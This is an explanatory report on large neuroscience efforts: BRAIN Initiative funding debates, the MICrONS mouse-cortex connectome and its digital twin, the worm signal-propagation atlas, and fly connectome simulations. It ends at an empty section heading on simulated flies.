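The best argument for BRAIN's approach is that a single mistake does limited damage. The Human Brain Project's leaders threw the whole project into crisis with one decision, to drop cognitive neuroscience. If a BRAIN grantee builds a microscope that doesn't work, only one grant is wasted, and if it does work, people who disagree about everything else can still use it, including those who prefer question-driven research.

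The approach also has single points of failure, though in different places. All the programme's laboratories depend on the same decisions in Congress. Nobody had to make the pieces fit together, and Ngai told The Transmitter that the initiative's data sat in nine disconnected repositories, a problem the Human Brain Project's platforms shared. Spreading the money also makes failure harder to see. The Human Brain Project had clearly not simulated a human brain, but BRAIN promised no single result whose absence would be as obvious.

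Critics worried early on that the programme would collect data without first deciding what questions to answer. *Input clustering and the microscale structure of local circuits*, a 2014 review, predicted that the new tools would produce "a mountain of data" and asked, "what is the question?" It recommended choosing circuits small enough to reconstruct completely and sophisticated enough to be worth explaining, such as the one that detects motion in a fruit fly's visual system.

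*In Silico*, a 2021 commentary, argued that fully understanding a circuit would require identifying the algorithm it follows, showing how the neurons carry it out, and describing the resulting activity simply. Recordings of activity don't reveal the algorithm on their own, just as the voltage logs didn't reveal the pocket calculator's, so the commentary called for several competing theories to test against the data.

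The working group anticipated this criticism. It made theory one of the seven priorities and wrote that the focus was "not on technology *per se*". Tools also help researchers decide between theories. If two theories differ on what a cell type does, researchers need a way to silence only that type. But the criticism seems fairer now than it was in 2014, because theory has no domain of its own in the new roadmap. The closest is NeuroAI.

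The other complaint is that large projects crowd out small laboratories, which was Weinberg's objection to big biology in general. While the budget was growing, NIH could fairly reply that BRAIN was not taking funds from other neuroscience, because Congress had voted new money for it. The initiative also made up less than a tenth of NIH's neuroscience spending.

That reply is weaker when the budget is shrinking. In 2024 NIH kept paying for existing grants and cancelled several planned rounds of new ones. Its priorities include securing the future of three large programmes, namely the successor to the cell census, BRAIN CONNECTS and the Armamentarium. Moriel Zelikowsky, a neurobiologist at the University of Utah, told The Transmitter that BRAIN used to fund risky research that fitted nowhere else at NIH, and that some proposals now have nowhere to go. This doesn't prove that the large programmes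 displaced the small ones, since funding grants several years at a time would have reduced the number of awards anyway. But NIH can cancel a competition that hasn't started more easily than it can stop a consortium that is halfway through making an atlas.

A newer scheme, the Integrated BRAIN Circuits Program, falls between the two. NIH announced it on 31 August 2026, and it offers around $1 million a year to teams of three to six investigators who agree to coordinate closely and share what they produce. Applicants had 38 days to apply, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). Such a short deadline probably favours people who already work together. The Senate committee tells agencies to allow at least 60 days for most grants where practicable, in the *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and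 Education* that accompanies its 2027 bill.

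## MICrONS: wiring and activity in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

The US government began the MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) programme in 2016 through the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence services. Its scientists recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one mouse's visual cortex, then mapped the wiring of the same tissue. The Human Brain Project's modellers had no wiring diagram like this and had to generate one from rules. IARPA wanted the diagram to improve machine learning.

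### What IARPA asked for

People can learn to recognise a new kind of object from one example, and can still recognise it when the picture is noisy or distorted. Software at the time was much worse at this. In its call for proposals, published by Intelligence Community News in *IARPA is soliciting proposals for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) research*, IARPA described the best algorithms as "brittle" and suggested that they differed from the brain in the details of how they work. It wanted researchers to find those details in cortex and build them into software.

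IARPA's original programme page, *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, sets a goal of "human-like proficiency" at three tasks: learning a category from a single example, sorting unlabelled examples into groups, and identifying what a scene contains. Jacob Vogelstein, who headed the programme, told Quanta Magazine (2016) that he wanted to "revolutionize machine learning". IARPA committed $100 million and recruited three teams, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*.

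On paper, the programme's strategy was more question-driven than the size of the dataset suggests. Participants were supposed to ask biological questions that bore on theories of computation, answer them by experiment, and turn the answers into algorithms. Unlike the Human Brain Project, the programme also had a fairly clear test of success, which was whether the new algorithms did better on the chosen tasks.

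### From an awake mouse to a wiring diagram

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was "no use asking for the impossible", such as the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) describes an attempt to obtain both.

The experiment began at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas, where researchers used calcium imaging to record excitatory neurons in an awake mouse. They held its head still under a microscope, let it walk on a treadmill, and showed it videos while a camera tracked its eye. They made 14 scans in about a week, each lasting around 84 minutes. For 64 of those minutes, the mouse saw ten-second clips from films, sports footage and a computer-generated world. For the rest, it saw artificial patterns of moving noise. In every scan, the researchers repeated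 six of the clips ten times to see which neurons responded reliably.

Together, the scans covered an estimated 75,909 neurons, but each scan covered only some of the depths, so no scan recorded all the neurons at once. The dataset does not include the inhibitory neurons' activity.

The researchers then shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute in Seattle, where technicians removed the tissue and used a machine to cut it into 27,972 slices, each 40 nanometres thick. People watched the machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if it was about to ruin several slices in a row. Five automated electron microscopes then photographed the slices over about six months, producing two petabytes of images.

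Software at Princeton aligned the images, traced the cells and detected the synapses. The reconstructed block measures about 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres and includes parts of four visual areas. It contains more than 200,000 cells, not all of them neurons. MICrONS Explorer, the project's data site, lists 523 million synapses. To check the software, the team marked 8,611 synapses by hand. The software had found 89 percent of them, and 96 percent of the synapses it reported were real.

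Researchers still had to match the activity record to the wiring diagram, because a video of glowing cells doesn't show where each cell is in the electron-microscope images. They marked 2,934 cell bodies and points on blood vessels that they could recognise in both datasets, and used these to align the two to within about four micrometres on average. Experts then matched 15,439 neurons individually. Software matched more than 37,000, and its matches were the same as the experts' for 83 percent of the neurons that both had matched.

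Proofreading is the least complete part. The software traces dendrites well but often loses axons, which are thinner. The consortium counted 84,035 separate neurons in the larger of the block's two sections, the only one that anyone has proofread. Only 1,433 of these (1.7 percent) had proofread axons in the version it published in 2025, and some of those axons were still incomplete. For one study, proofreaders followed every branch of 85 excitatory neurons, about 0.1 percent of the total. A long axon can need 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week.

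The map is more useful than these percentages suggest, because each proofread axon has hundreds or thousands of synapses, and the software usually assigns the receiving side of a synapse to the right cell. Researchers can look up almost 70,000 synapses from 94 proofread excitatory axons onto about 20,000 neurons. They can study which neurons a proofread cell sends signals to, but they usually can't follow a signal from neuron to neuron across the block, because most of the receiving neurons' axons contain errors.

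### Similar neurons connect

A neuron in the visual cortex responds to particular features in one part of the animal's view, such as a vertical edge at the upper left. Earlier studies found that excitatory neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect to each other, a pattern neuroscientists call like-to-like wiring. Most of these studies covered a single layer of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pattern also holds between layers and between visual areas.

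They had to rule out a less interesting explanation. If similar neurons tend to have axons and dendrites in the same places, they will have more opportunities to connect, and the rule might follow from geometry alone. So the team took 148 neurons with proofread axons and compared each one with three groups:

- neurons it connected to (4,811 across the whole study);
- neurons whose dendrites came within five micrometres of its axon but formed no synapse with it;
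- neurons in the same region whose dendrites never came that close.

The MICrONS researchers used a trained network to simulate neurons' responses to 250 video clips, then measured how similarly each pair of neurons responded. The results were similar when they used the mouse's recorded responses to fewer clips.

Connected neurons responded most alike, followed by pairs that came close without forming a synapse, and then pairs that never came close. Geometry explains part of this rule, since axons tend to run near the dendrites of similar neurons, but neurons also form synapses selectively among the cells within reach. Within V1, they made roughly one synapse for every millimetre that an axon and a dendrite ran side by side, and more when the two cells responded alike. The rule also held within the higher visual areas and in both directions between them and V1.

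The simulation also let the team separate what a neuron responds to from where in the animal's view it responds. Axons ran further alongside the dendrites of neurons that matched their own in either respect, but whether they formed a synapse there depended mostly on what the two neurons responded to. To see this difference, neuroscientists needed a reconstruction dense enough to show the connections that could have formed but didn't.

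The rule predicts little about any particular synapse, though. Similar pairs had larger synapses, but the correlation was 0.032, so similarity accounted for about a tenth of one percent of the variation in size. Errors in the map probably make the effect on whether cells connect look smaller than it is, because a missed synapse can cause a connected pair to be counted as unconnected.

To explore what the rule might be for, Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network of 1,000 model neurons to classify images. Like-to-like connections became more common during training, although nobody had designed the network to have them. Removing them hurt performance more than removing random connections of the same strength. This makes it plausible that like-to-like wiring helps an animal see, though the network shares little with a mouse. The mouse data can't confirm that, or show whether neurons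 connect because they respond alike or the reverse.

In the layer that earlier studies had examined most, however, connected pairs were no more alike than unconnected ones when the team compared neurons only by the angle of edge they preferred. They suspected this was because most neurons in this patch of V1 happen to prefer similar angles. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, a 2026 follow-up, used a richer measure in the same layer, comparing neurons by the images that most excite them. Neurons in the 706 connected pairs were again more alike than those in near misses. This supports the team's suspicion, but the data came from the same mouse, so they don't show how widely the rule holds in others.

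### Inhibitory cells choose their targets

Schneider-Mizell, Bodor and colleagues (2024) tested whether inhibition dampens whichever neurons are nearby, as scientists have often assumed. Their paper, *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*, is a preprint of one of the papers that *Nature* published in 2025. They studied 1,352 neurons in a column spanning every layer of the cortex, and mapped more than 70,000 synapses made by the inhibitory ones.

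Schneider-Mizell and colleagues sorted inhibitory neurons partly by where their synapses landed, such as near another cell's body, further out on its dendrites, or on other inhibitory cells. They sorted excitatory neurons by shape and by the synapses they received. Many inhibitory cells connected preferentially to certain types of excitatory neuron even though other types were mixed in among them, so the position of the excitatory neurons could not explain the preference. The team also found "motif groups", sets of different inhibitory cells that converge on the same targets, some near the cell body and some on the dendrites. One newly identified class specialises in inhibiting basket cells, which are themselves inhibitory, so its activity may release excitatory neurons from inhibition.

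Other scientists have reached compatible conclusions from the data. In *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome*, Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues (2024), of the Blue Brain Project, also reported targeted inhibition. In a related study, Bodor, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues (2025) found that one type of large excitatory neuron mainly contacts inhibitory cells nearby but contacts more excitatory cells where its axon reaches other areas.

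Mariela Petkova, a Harvard biophysicist outside the project, told The New York Times (2025) that "finding wiring rules is a win" because it means the brain is less messy than people thought. The rules narrow the options for simulating cortex, since a model with blanket inhibition is now harder to defend. But the team didn't record from the inhibitory cells, so the dataset doesn't show when the different types fire. Researchers could find out with gene-targeted tools like those the BRAIN Initiative funds, once they know which genes each type expresses. Another of the 2025 papers began to work this out.

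### A digital twin of the visual cortex

The programme's best predictions come from a "digital twin", an artificial network trained to respond to videos as a particular animal's neurons would. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes the network, which has four parts. One corrects for where the mouse is looking, and another accounts for its running and pupil size, which indicate how alert it is. The largest part, the core, turns the video into visual features. The last part predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of those features at one place in the animal's view.

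Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the other parts to new mice, so the network didn't have to learn how mouse vision works from scratch for each animal. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse, the typical correlation between predicted and real responses to new videos passed 0.65, where 1 is the best score possible given how variable the neurons are. Networks trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour of recordings to do as well.

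The harder test used five kinds of stimuli unlike the training videos: still photographs, drifting stripes, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots. The twin predicted responses to all five better than networks trained on one mouse did. For neurons that strongly preferred edges at a certain angle, its estimate of that angle was typically within four degrees of the estimate from real recordings. A model that had only memorised the statistics of natural video would probably not have done this well.

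This is still prediction, and the person with the pocket calculator could make similar predictions from the voltage logs. Ding and colleagues, who used the twin throughout their study, say they treat it "as a black box". Nobody has worked out from its parameters how a mouse recognises anything. The twin's structure also doesn't follow the mouse's wiring. The simulated neurons each take their input from the shared core and don't send signals to each other. The twin has no synapses, so a researcher can't cut one to see what happens.

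The team trained the twin without the wiring data, and most of the training data came from mice whose brains had not been sliced. The programme's most successful predictions therefore needed the activity records but not the connectome. The team could then use the twin to correctly predict which of 11 anatomical types a neuron belonged to in 32 percent of cases, against 9 percent by chance. This decoding result doesn't show that a neuron's type explains its responses.

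The twin is most useful for trying out experiments. A mouse will watch videos for a limited time, and the MICrONS mouse had to be killed before anyone could map its wiring, but researchers can still run as many videos as they like through its twin. Ding and colleagues used the twin to compare neurons on 250 clips, whereas the real mouse had seen only six clips enough times for a reliable comparison. In separate tests on other mice, the twin's estimates of similarity were more accurate than estimates from six recorded clips.

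Researchers can also use the twin to find an image that should excite one neuron as strongly as possible, then test it on a living mouse. If the neuron responds as predicted, they have learned something specific about what it detects, which a theory of vision would have to explain. If it doesn't, they have found a fault in the twin. The test matters because the twin has biases. For example, it tends to place neurons' preferred locations closer to the centre of the screen than standard measurements do. It also covers only mice that watch passively with their heads held still, so it can't predict what the same neurons do when an animal is using its vision for a task.

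### Did machine learning benefit?

IARPA reports some success in using neuroscience to improve algorithms. According to *MICrONS*, the agency's current page on the programme, researchers demonstrated in mid-2019 that an algorithm informed by neuroscience could "outperform the state of the art". By the end of the programme, they had delivered algorithms that coped better with noise when analysing difficult scenes. The page doesn't name the algorithms or tests, or give the margins, so outsiders can't tell from it how large the advance was.

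The mid-2019 result is also unlikely to have come from the finished map, because the project did not release its first reconstruction of the cubic millimetre until June 2021. The algorithm may have drawn on activity recordings, earlier and smaller maps, or general knowledge about the brain. If so, the result would not show that IARPA needed the wiring of a cubic millimetre to get it. IARPA's *MICrONS* (2022), a summary sheet from January of that year, still describes human-like performance as something the algorithms "are expected to achieve".

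The consortium's 2025 paper presents a dataset, tools for analysing it and a first set of findings about cortex, but no new learning algorithm for engineers to use. By then, AI had visibly influenced neuroscience more than the reverse. Neural networks had traced the cells and found the synapses, and the consortium says advances in AI inspired the digital twin.

Juan Lerma, a Spanish neuroscientist outside the project, was more hopeful. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Published a detailed map of the connections between brain cells in mice* (2025), he argued that brains and artificial networks share the new wiring principles, and that the principles are therefore fundamental information for designing artificial networks. They may be, but the artificial network in Ding and colleagues' study developed like-to-like wiring through ordinary training. If networks already develop this wiring without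 being designed to, engineers gain little from knowing the rule.

Other outside scientists mostly judged MICrONS as neuroscience, and they admired it. Davi Bock of the University of Vermont called it a milestone. Rafael Yuste, whose proposal to record every spike helped start the BRAIN Initiative, thought the results worthy of a Nobel Prize, but also compared them to one of many bricks in a huge building. Gregory Jefferis of Cambridge called the work "heroic" and said anyone hoping to map a whole mouse brain still had "a mountain to climb".

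The experiment itself probably explains part of the gap between the goal and the results. IARPA wanted to know how a brain learns to recognise something from one example, but the mouse in the final dataset watched videos for a week with no task, so it wasn't learning to recognise anything. The electron microscopes then captured its synapses at a single moment, so researchers can't see how experience had changed them. They can look for arrangements that a learning rule might leave behind, as Ding and colleagues did, but several rules could leave the same arrangement, and a better map of the same tissue wouldn't solve these problems.

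The dataset remains useful for structural questions. The National Institutes of Health now funds the Virtual Observatory of the Cortex, through which scientists can ask proofreaders to correct the tracings of the cells they need for a study. The needs of individual studies therefore increasingly determine which parts of the map become accurate. Researchers also used the tracing and proofreading software to finish the wiring diagram of an entire adult fruit fly brain, which is small enough to proofread throughout.

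## Predicting activity from a complete wiring diagram: the worm and the fly

The digital twin of the mouse's visual cortex predicted activity without any wiring data. Other scientists have started with a complete wiring diagram and tried to predict what the neurons will do. They can do this only in animals small enough for someone to have traced every neuron. For most of the past forty years, that meant the roundworm *C. elegans*.

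### The worm's wiring diagram

John White and colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes a major gap in the diagram's coverage of the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Other researchers had filled this gap by assuming that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest.

The diagram also differs from worm to worm. Quanta Magazine's *New Brain Maps Can Predict Behaviors* reports that as many as 40 percent of connections differed among eight genetically identical worms of different ages. The connections that varied were weaker than the shared ones, and connections with 100 or more synapses were consistent.

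Biologists have used the diagram to plan and interpret experiments. In one study that Quanta Magazine describes, researchers recorded the neurons of eight mating worms and matched the activity to the wiring. The patterns were consistent enough to predict the behaviour of a ninth worm. The researchers then destroyed one of the five neurons involved in turning around a mate, and the worm could no longer turn. The team had recordings as well as the wiring to guide this intervention.

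### Stimulating one neuron at a time

A harder test is to predict from the wiring alone what happens when a given neuron becomes active. Randi, Sharma and colleagues made the measurements needed for this test in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light, glow when calcium rises, and carry coloured labels that identify them. They held 113 worms still under a microscope. Every 30 seconds, they aimed a laser at one neuron for up to half a second and recorded how the others responded.

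The experiments covered 186 of the 188 neurons in the worm's head and 23,433 pairs of them, about two-thirds of all possible pairs. The team called a pair functionally connected if stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent, met this strict standard. A smaller response didn't rule out a connection, so the team left many pairs undecided. A functional connection can also be indirect, with the signal passing through other neurons on the way.

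The wiring partly predicted the results. Neurons that share a synapse were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart. But a large fraction of the directly wired pairs met an equally strict standard for having no functional connection.

Signals can take indirect routes, so comparing each response with the number of synapses between the stimulated and responding neurons would be an unfair test of the connectome. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, guessed from gene expression whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and made common assumptions about how fast neurons react. Then they stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time, as they had the real ones.

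Pairs with large simulated responses tended to have larger real ones, but the overall agreement in response size was poor. The team measured it with R², a statistic that equals 1 for a perfect match. The simulation scored below 0, which is the score for guessing the average response for every pair.

One possible reason was that the team had guessed the strengths and signs wrongly. To check, they used software to find the strengths and signs that best fitted the measured responses, using only the connections in the wiring diagram. The match improved but was still poor, so the diagram seemed to lack some of the routes that signals take.

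### Signals outside the synapses

Neurons can also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. These chemicals include neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons usually store in packets called dense-core vesicles. An electron microscope can't show which distant cells respond to them, so a connectome omits these signaling routes.

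Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts the release of these packets. The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections than normal worms. Their responses matched the wiring-based simulation somewhat better, but still poorly.

The clearest case was a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. In normal worms, stimulating RID caused strong responses in three types of neuron, although the simulation had predicted no response in them. In the mutants, these responses shrank or disappeared. All three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. The shortest routes to them through the wiring rely on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms.

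The team then found 53 other pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms but demonstrably not in the mutants. Signals travelled about as fast within these pairs as within others. Neuroscientists already knew that neuropeptides can slowly make neurons more or less excitable, but here they seemed to transmit signals between neurons as an ordinary synapse does, sometimes in under a second.

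The measured responses also predicted the neurons' activity without stimulation better than the wiring did. The team recorded this spontaneous activity in separate worms that lacked the light-sensitive protein, and looked for pairs of neurons whose activity tended to rise and fall together. Raw synapse counts predicted these pairings poorly, the wiring-based simulation did somewhat better, and a simulation built from the measured responses did best.

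These results do not show that the wiring is unimportant. The simulation relied on assumed reaction times, and wrong assumptions would have worsened its score. The genetic changes also slowed the worms, which crawled at 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Drifting chemicals may matter more in a worm than in a larger brain, where they would have to travel further. But the RID result doesn't depend on the simulation, since the diagram shows that RID has hardly any outgoing synapses.

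Modellers can now check a worm simulation against measurements that can prove it wrong. The Human Brain Project often lacked such measurements for its own simulations. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, for example, describes a simulation of neurons that control crawling. The modellers stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time and compared the responses with those that Randi's team had measured.

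### Three maps of the fly

A fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm. It walks, flies, courts and remembers, and geneticists have bred thousands of strains in which they can switch particular neurons on or off. Three large mapping projects have now covered its brain, and two of them also cover its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord.

In 2024, the FlyWire Consortium published the first wiring diagram of a whole adult fly brain, that of a seven-day-old female, in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. Software traced the cells, and scientists and volunteers proofread the traces. The current version has 139,255 neurons, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*.

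The FlyWire map ends at the neck, so researchers could not follow the brain's signals to the legs or wings. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, describes a map of a single fly's intact brain and nerve cord. The map has about 140,000 neurons in the brain and 20,000 in the cord. About 1,300 neurons carry signals down through the neck and 1,800 carry them up. The team concluded that local circuits mostly control each leg, wing or mouthpart, and that these circuits coordinate with one another. Many neuroscientists had expected a central controller in the brain. Wei-Chung Allen Lee, one of the study's leaders, said the map had shown that "most of our hypotheses are too simple", according to Business News This Week.

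In September 2026, a group led from the Janelia Research Campus, Cambridge and Google published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The map contains 166,700 neurons, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026). The team compared it with the female maps and found that the sexes share about 95 percent of their brain cells. The remaining 5 percent include a network that appears to coordinate male courtship and fighting, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. One member of the group called its diagram of the taste system a "hypothesis-generation tool", meaning that it helps scientists choose which neurons to manipulate next.

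Reported synapse counts for these maps vary widely, partly because people count different things. The FlyWire paper gives 100 million as the order of magnitude for a fly's brain. A widely used version of the FlyWire data has about 50 million synapses between more than 125,000 neurons. *Network Statistics* counts 2.7 million "connections", each a pair of neurons joined by enough synapses to pass a threshold. UKRI, which helped fund the male map, gives 124 million synaptic connections for it. The male map includes the nerve cord, and the teams used different methods to find synapses, so these counts don't show that males have more than twice as many synapses as females.

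The maps also show how well one fly represents others. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared FlyWire with an earlier partial map and found that the number of synapses joining two cell types varied surprisingly from fly to fly, and even between the two sides of one brain. Connections with more than 10 synapses were nearly always present in both animals, so a model that depends on the strong connections should apply to most flies.

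### One rule for every neuron

A fly that tastes sugar sticks out its proboscis, a trunk-like mouthpart, and drinks. Biologists had already worked out many of the neurons involved, so this was a good place to test a simulation. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of the FlyWire brain with the same simple rule for each one:

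dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

g → g + w, whenever a spike arrives

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the input it is receiving. Without input, the voltage drifts back to its resting value, V_rest, which is −52 millivolts (mV), with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. The input fades faster, with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 mV, the neuron spikes, drops back to −52 mV, and can't spike again for 2.2 milliseconds.

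The model uses the connectome to set w, the amount that each incoming spike adds to g. The size of w is 0.275 mV multiplied by the number of synapses between the two neurons, and w is positive if the sending neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. Other software had predicted whether each neuron was excitatory or inhibitory from the electron-microscope images. For example, one spike arriving through 100 excitatory synapses adds 27.5 mV to g. Because g fades quickly, the voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV, which is short of the 7 mV needed to spike. If a second spike arrives ten milliseconds after the first, the total rise passes 7 mV and the neuron fires.

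The 0.275 was the only number the team was free to choose, and the rest came from earlier measurements and models. In the Blue Brain simulation, by contrast, software had to search for suitable ion channels for each kind of neuron. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron would fire at all and what would happen if they silenced it. They did not expect their simulated firing rates to be accurate.

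The researchers first stimulated the simulated fly's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. MN9 fired every time. To check whether this depended on the wiring, they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections and repeated the stimulation. MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 shuffled brains.

Next they compared the simulation with living flies. They used strains in which light activates one type of neuron, and tested 106 types that they could find in the connectome. The simulation predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did. It predicted no effect for the other 95, but 4 of them had one.

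The simulation was therefore right about 101 of 106 types, or 95 percent. That figure slightly overstates its success, because only 14 types had any effect, so guessing "no effect" every time would have been right 87 percent of the time. It is more impressive that the simulation identified 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 percent were correct. Excluding this screen, 84 percent were correct.

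Some of the correct predictions were surprising. The Ir94e taste neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work suggested that they attract flies to food, but activating them in the simulation made MN9 fire less. When the team activated them in real flies, the flies became less likely to extend their proboscis to weak sugar water. The simulation also correctly predicted that bitter-sensing neurons would override even a strong taste of sugar and that the Ir94e neurons would not.

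The simulation came closest to an explanation in a different circuit, the one that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, which helps trigger grooming. One group has 103 synapses onto aBN1 and the other has 78. Only the first group activated aBN1, both in the simulation and in recordings from real flies, although one would expect both groups to do so from the synapse counts. The simulation suggested that the second group fails because it also excites three inhibitory neurons that suppress aBN1. When the team silenced those three neurons in the simulation, the second group could activate aBN1 too. Nobody had yet tried this in a fly, but a wiring diagram ought to make specific, testable mechanisms like this one easier to find.

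The failures had recognisable causes. No simulated neuron fires unless something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron that is already quiet does nothing. In a real fly, a neuron called Phantom extends the proboscis, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron and so releasing the cells beyond it. The simulation missed this, along with the role of a neuron called Usnea, which strongly affects feeding. The team suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, so they disabled a gene it needs to make them, and the flies behaved as though Usnea had been silenced. Randi's team found the same kind of omission in the worm.

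The worm and fly simulations were tested differently, which may be part of why the fly one looks much more successful. Randi's team tested predictions of the size of the response in every pair of neurons they could measure. Shiu's team mostly tested yes-or-no predictions about two well-studied reflexes, in which signals travel from the senses to a motor neuron in a few steps. Rough estimates of connection strength are more likely to give the right answer in the second kind of test.

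### Learning the missing values from a task

Real neurons don't all follow the same rule. Some react faster than others, and the strength of a synapse may depend on which types of cell it connects. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tried to infer these differences from the task the circuit performs.

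They started with 64 types of neuron, connected as they are in the fly's visual system. Modellers usually describe a network like this with an equation for each neuron:

τ dV/dt = −V + V_rest + (sum of w × f(V_other) over all the neurons that connect to it) + light

V is the neuron's activity, and V_rest is its activity at rest. The function f converts another neuron's activity into that neuron's output, which is typically zero until the neuron is active enough. Each w is the number of synapses multiplied by the strength of one synapse. "Light" is the signal from the eye, which only some neurons receive.

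The connectome shows which neurons connect and how many synapses join them, but not the strength of a synapse, a neuron's resting potential (V_rest), or τ, which sets how quickly a neuron reacts. The researchers therefore treated these unknown properties as parameters and trained them, as one would train an artificial network. They kept the wiring fixed, showed the network video clips of moving scenes, and adjusted the parameters until the network could detect the motion. Jakob Macke, one of the team's leaders, told Michigan Public (2024) that building accurate models is the only way to understand something as complex as a brain.

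The training did not use recordings from flies, so the team could test the trained network's predictions on held-out data, using recordings that other scientists had already published. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which uses the model, the wiring and the task together were enough to predict activity across the motion-detecting system. With an ordinary network trained to detect motion, the team would not have known which unit to compare with which cell in the fly.

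This approach requires knowing beforehand what the circuit does. Biologists have known for decades that flies detect motion and roughly where they do it, but nobody could write down a task for most of the brain. The network also has many more adjustable values than Shiu's model, which has only one. Shiu and colleagues cite 734 for one connectome model trained on a task. That is still few for tens of thousands of neurons, and it is possible because cells of the same type can share their values. Lappalainen and colleagues found that the method is more likely to work when each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, as is generally the case in brains. Such a sparse wiring diagram rules out most of the ways in which a network could do the task.

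Sebastian Seung, who helped lead the FlyWire project, sees models like these as an answer to people who doubted that wiring diagrams would be useful. He told The Transmitter that the models are starting "an entirely new field", which he calls connectome-based brain simulation.

### How the same wiring can produce different activity

A neural network can produce the right output without having the right activity inside. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this problem in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, using pairs of artificial networks. In each pair, a "teacher" network stands in for the brain, and a "student" network has the same wiring but not the same neuron and synapse properties. Training adjusts the student's properties until its output matches the teacher's. They found that the two networks could perform the same task while their neurons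 behaved differently, so the wiring was often not enough to determine the activity.

A network of two neurons is enough to see how this can happen. Suppose that neuron A receives a constant input of 10 and excites neuron B, and that B inhibits A. A's activity is 10 minus B's activity. B's activity is A's activity multiplied by some number k, which says how responsive B is:

A = 10 − B

B = k × A

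If k is 1, both neurons settle at 5. If k is 4, A settles at 2 and B at 8. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from it which neuron will be more active. B's speed also matters. If B reacts slowly, A will jump to nearly 10 before B can bring it down.

Now suppose someone records A and finds that its activity is 2. Because A is 10 minus B, B must be 8, and k must be 4. They now know B's activity without having recorded it. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found similarly, in larger networks, that once they also made the student match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, its other neurons tended to match as well. Their theory can also rank the neurons by how much recording each one would reveal, according to a summary of Beiran's talk at World Wide (2024), so an experimenter could choose which to record first.

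The example is easy because everything except k is known. A real brain has thousands of unknown values, and chemicals can change them from one minute to the next. In lobsters and crabs, a small circuit that controls the stomach muscles changes its rhythm in response to about 20 such chemicals, while its wiring stays the same. Recordings from a hungry animal may therefore not settle how the same circuit behaves in a fed one. (Researchers who study language models don't face this gap, since they already have the exact strength of every connection.)

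This result is compatible with the success of the fly simulations. Shiu's team asked coarse questions about short pathways, and Lappalainen's team had a well-understood task and a sparse circuit. Another simple spiking model, of the fly's heading circuit, also reproduced the activity seen in real flies. Problems are more likely in networks with many loops, where a small error in one neuron's properties can feed back and grow.

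Nobody has yet made the equivalent of the worm's signal atlas for the fly. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* uses the wiring to decide where to begin mapping how neurons affect each other (the "effectome"). In a simplified mathematical model based on the connectome, activity splits into many small circuits, and stimulating one has little effect outside it. If that is true of real flies, researchers could study the circuits one at a time. Earlier analyses suggested that the circuits would be less separate, because nearly any two neurons in the fly's brain are only a few steps apart. Only experiments that stimulate neurons in flies can settle the question.

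### Simulated flies with bodies and video games

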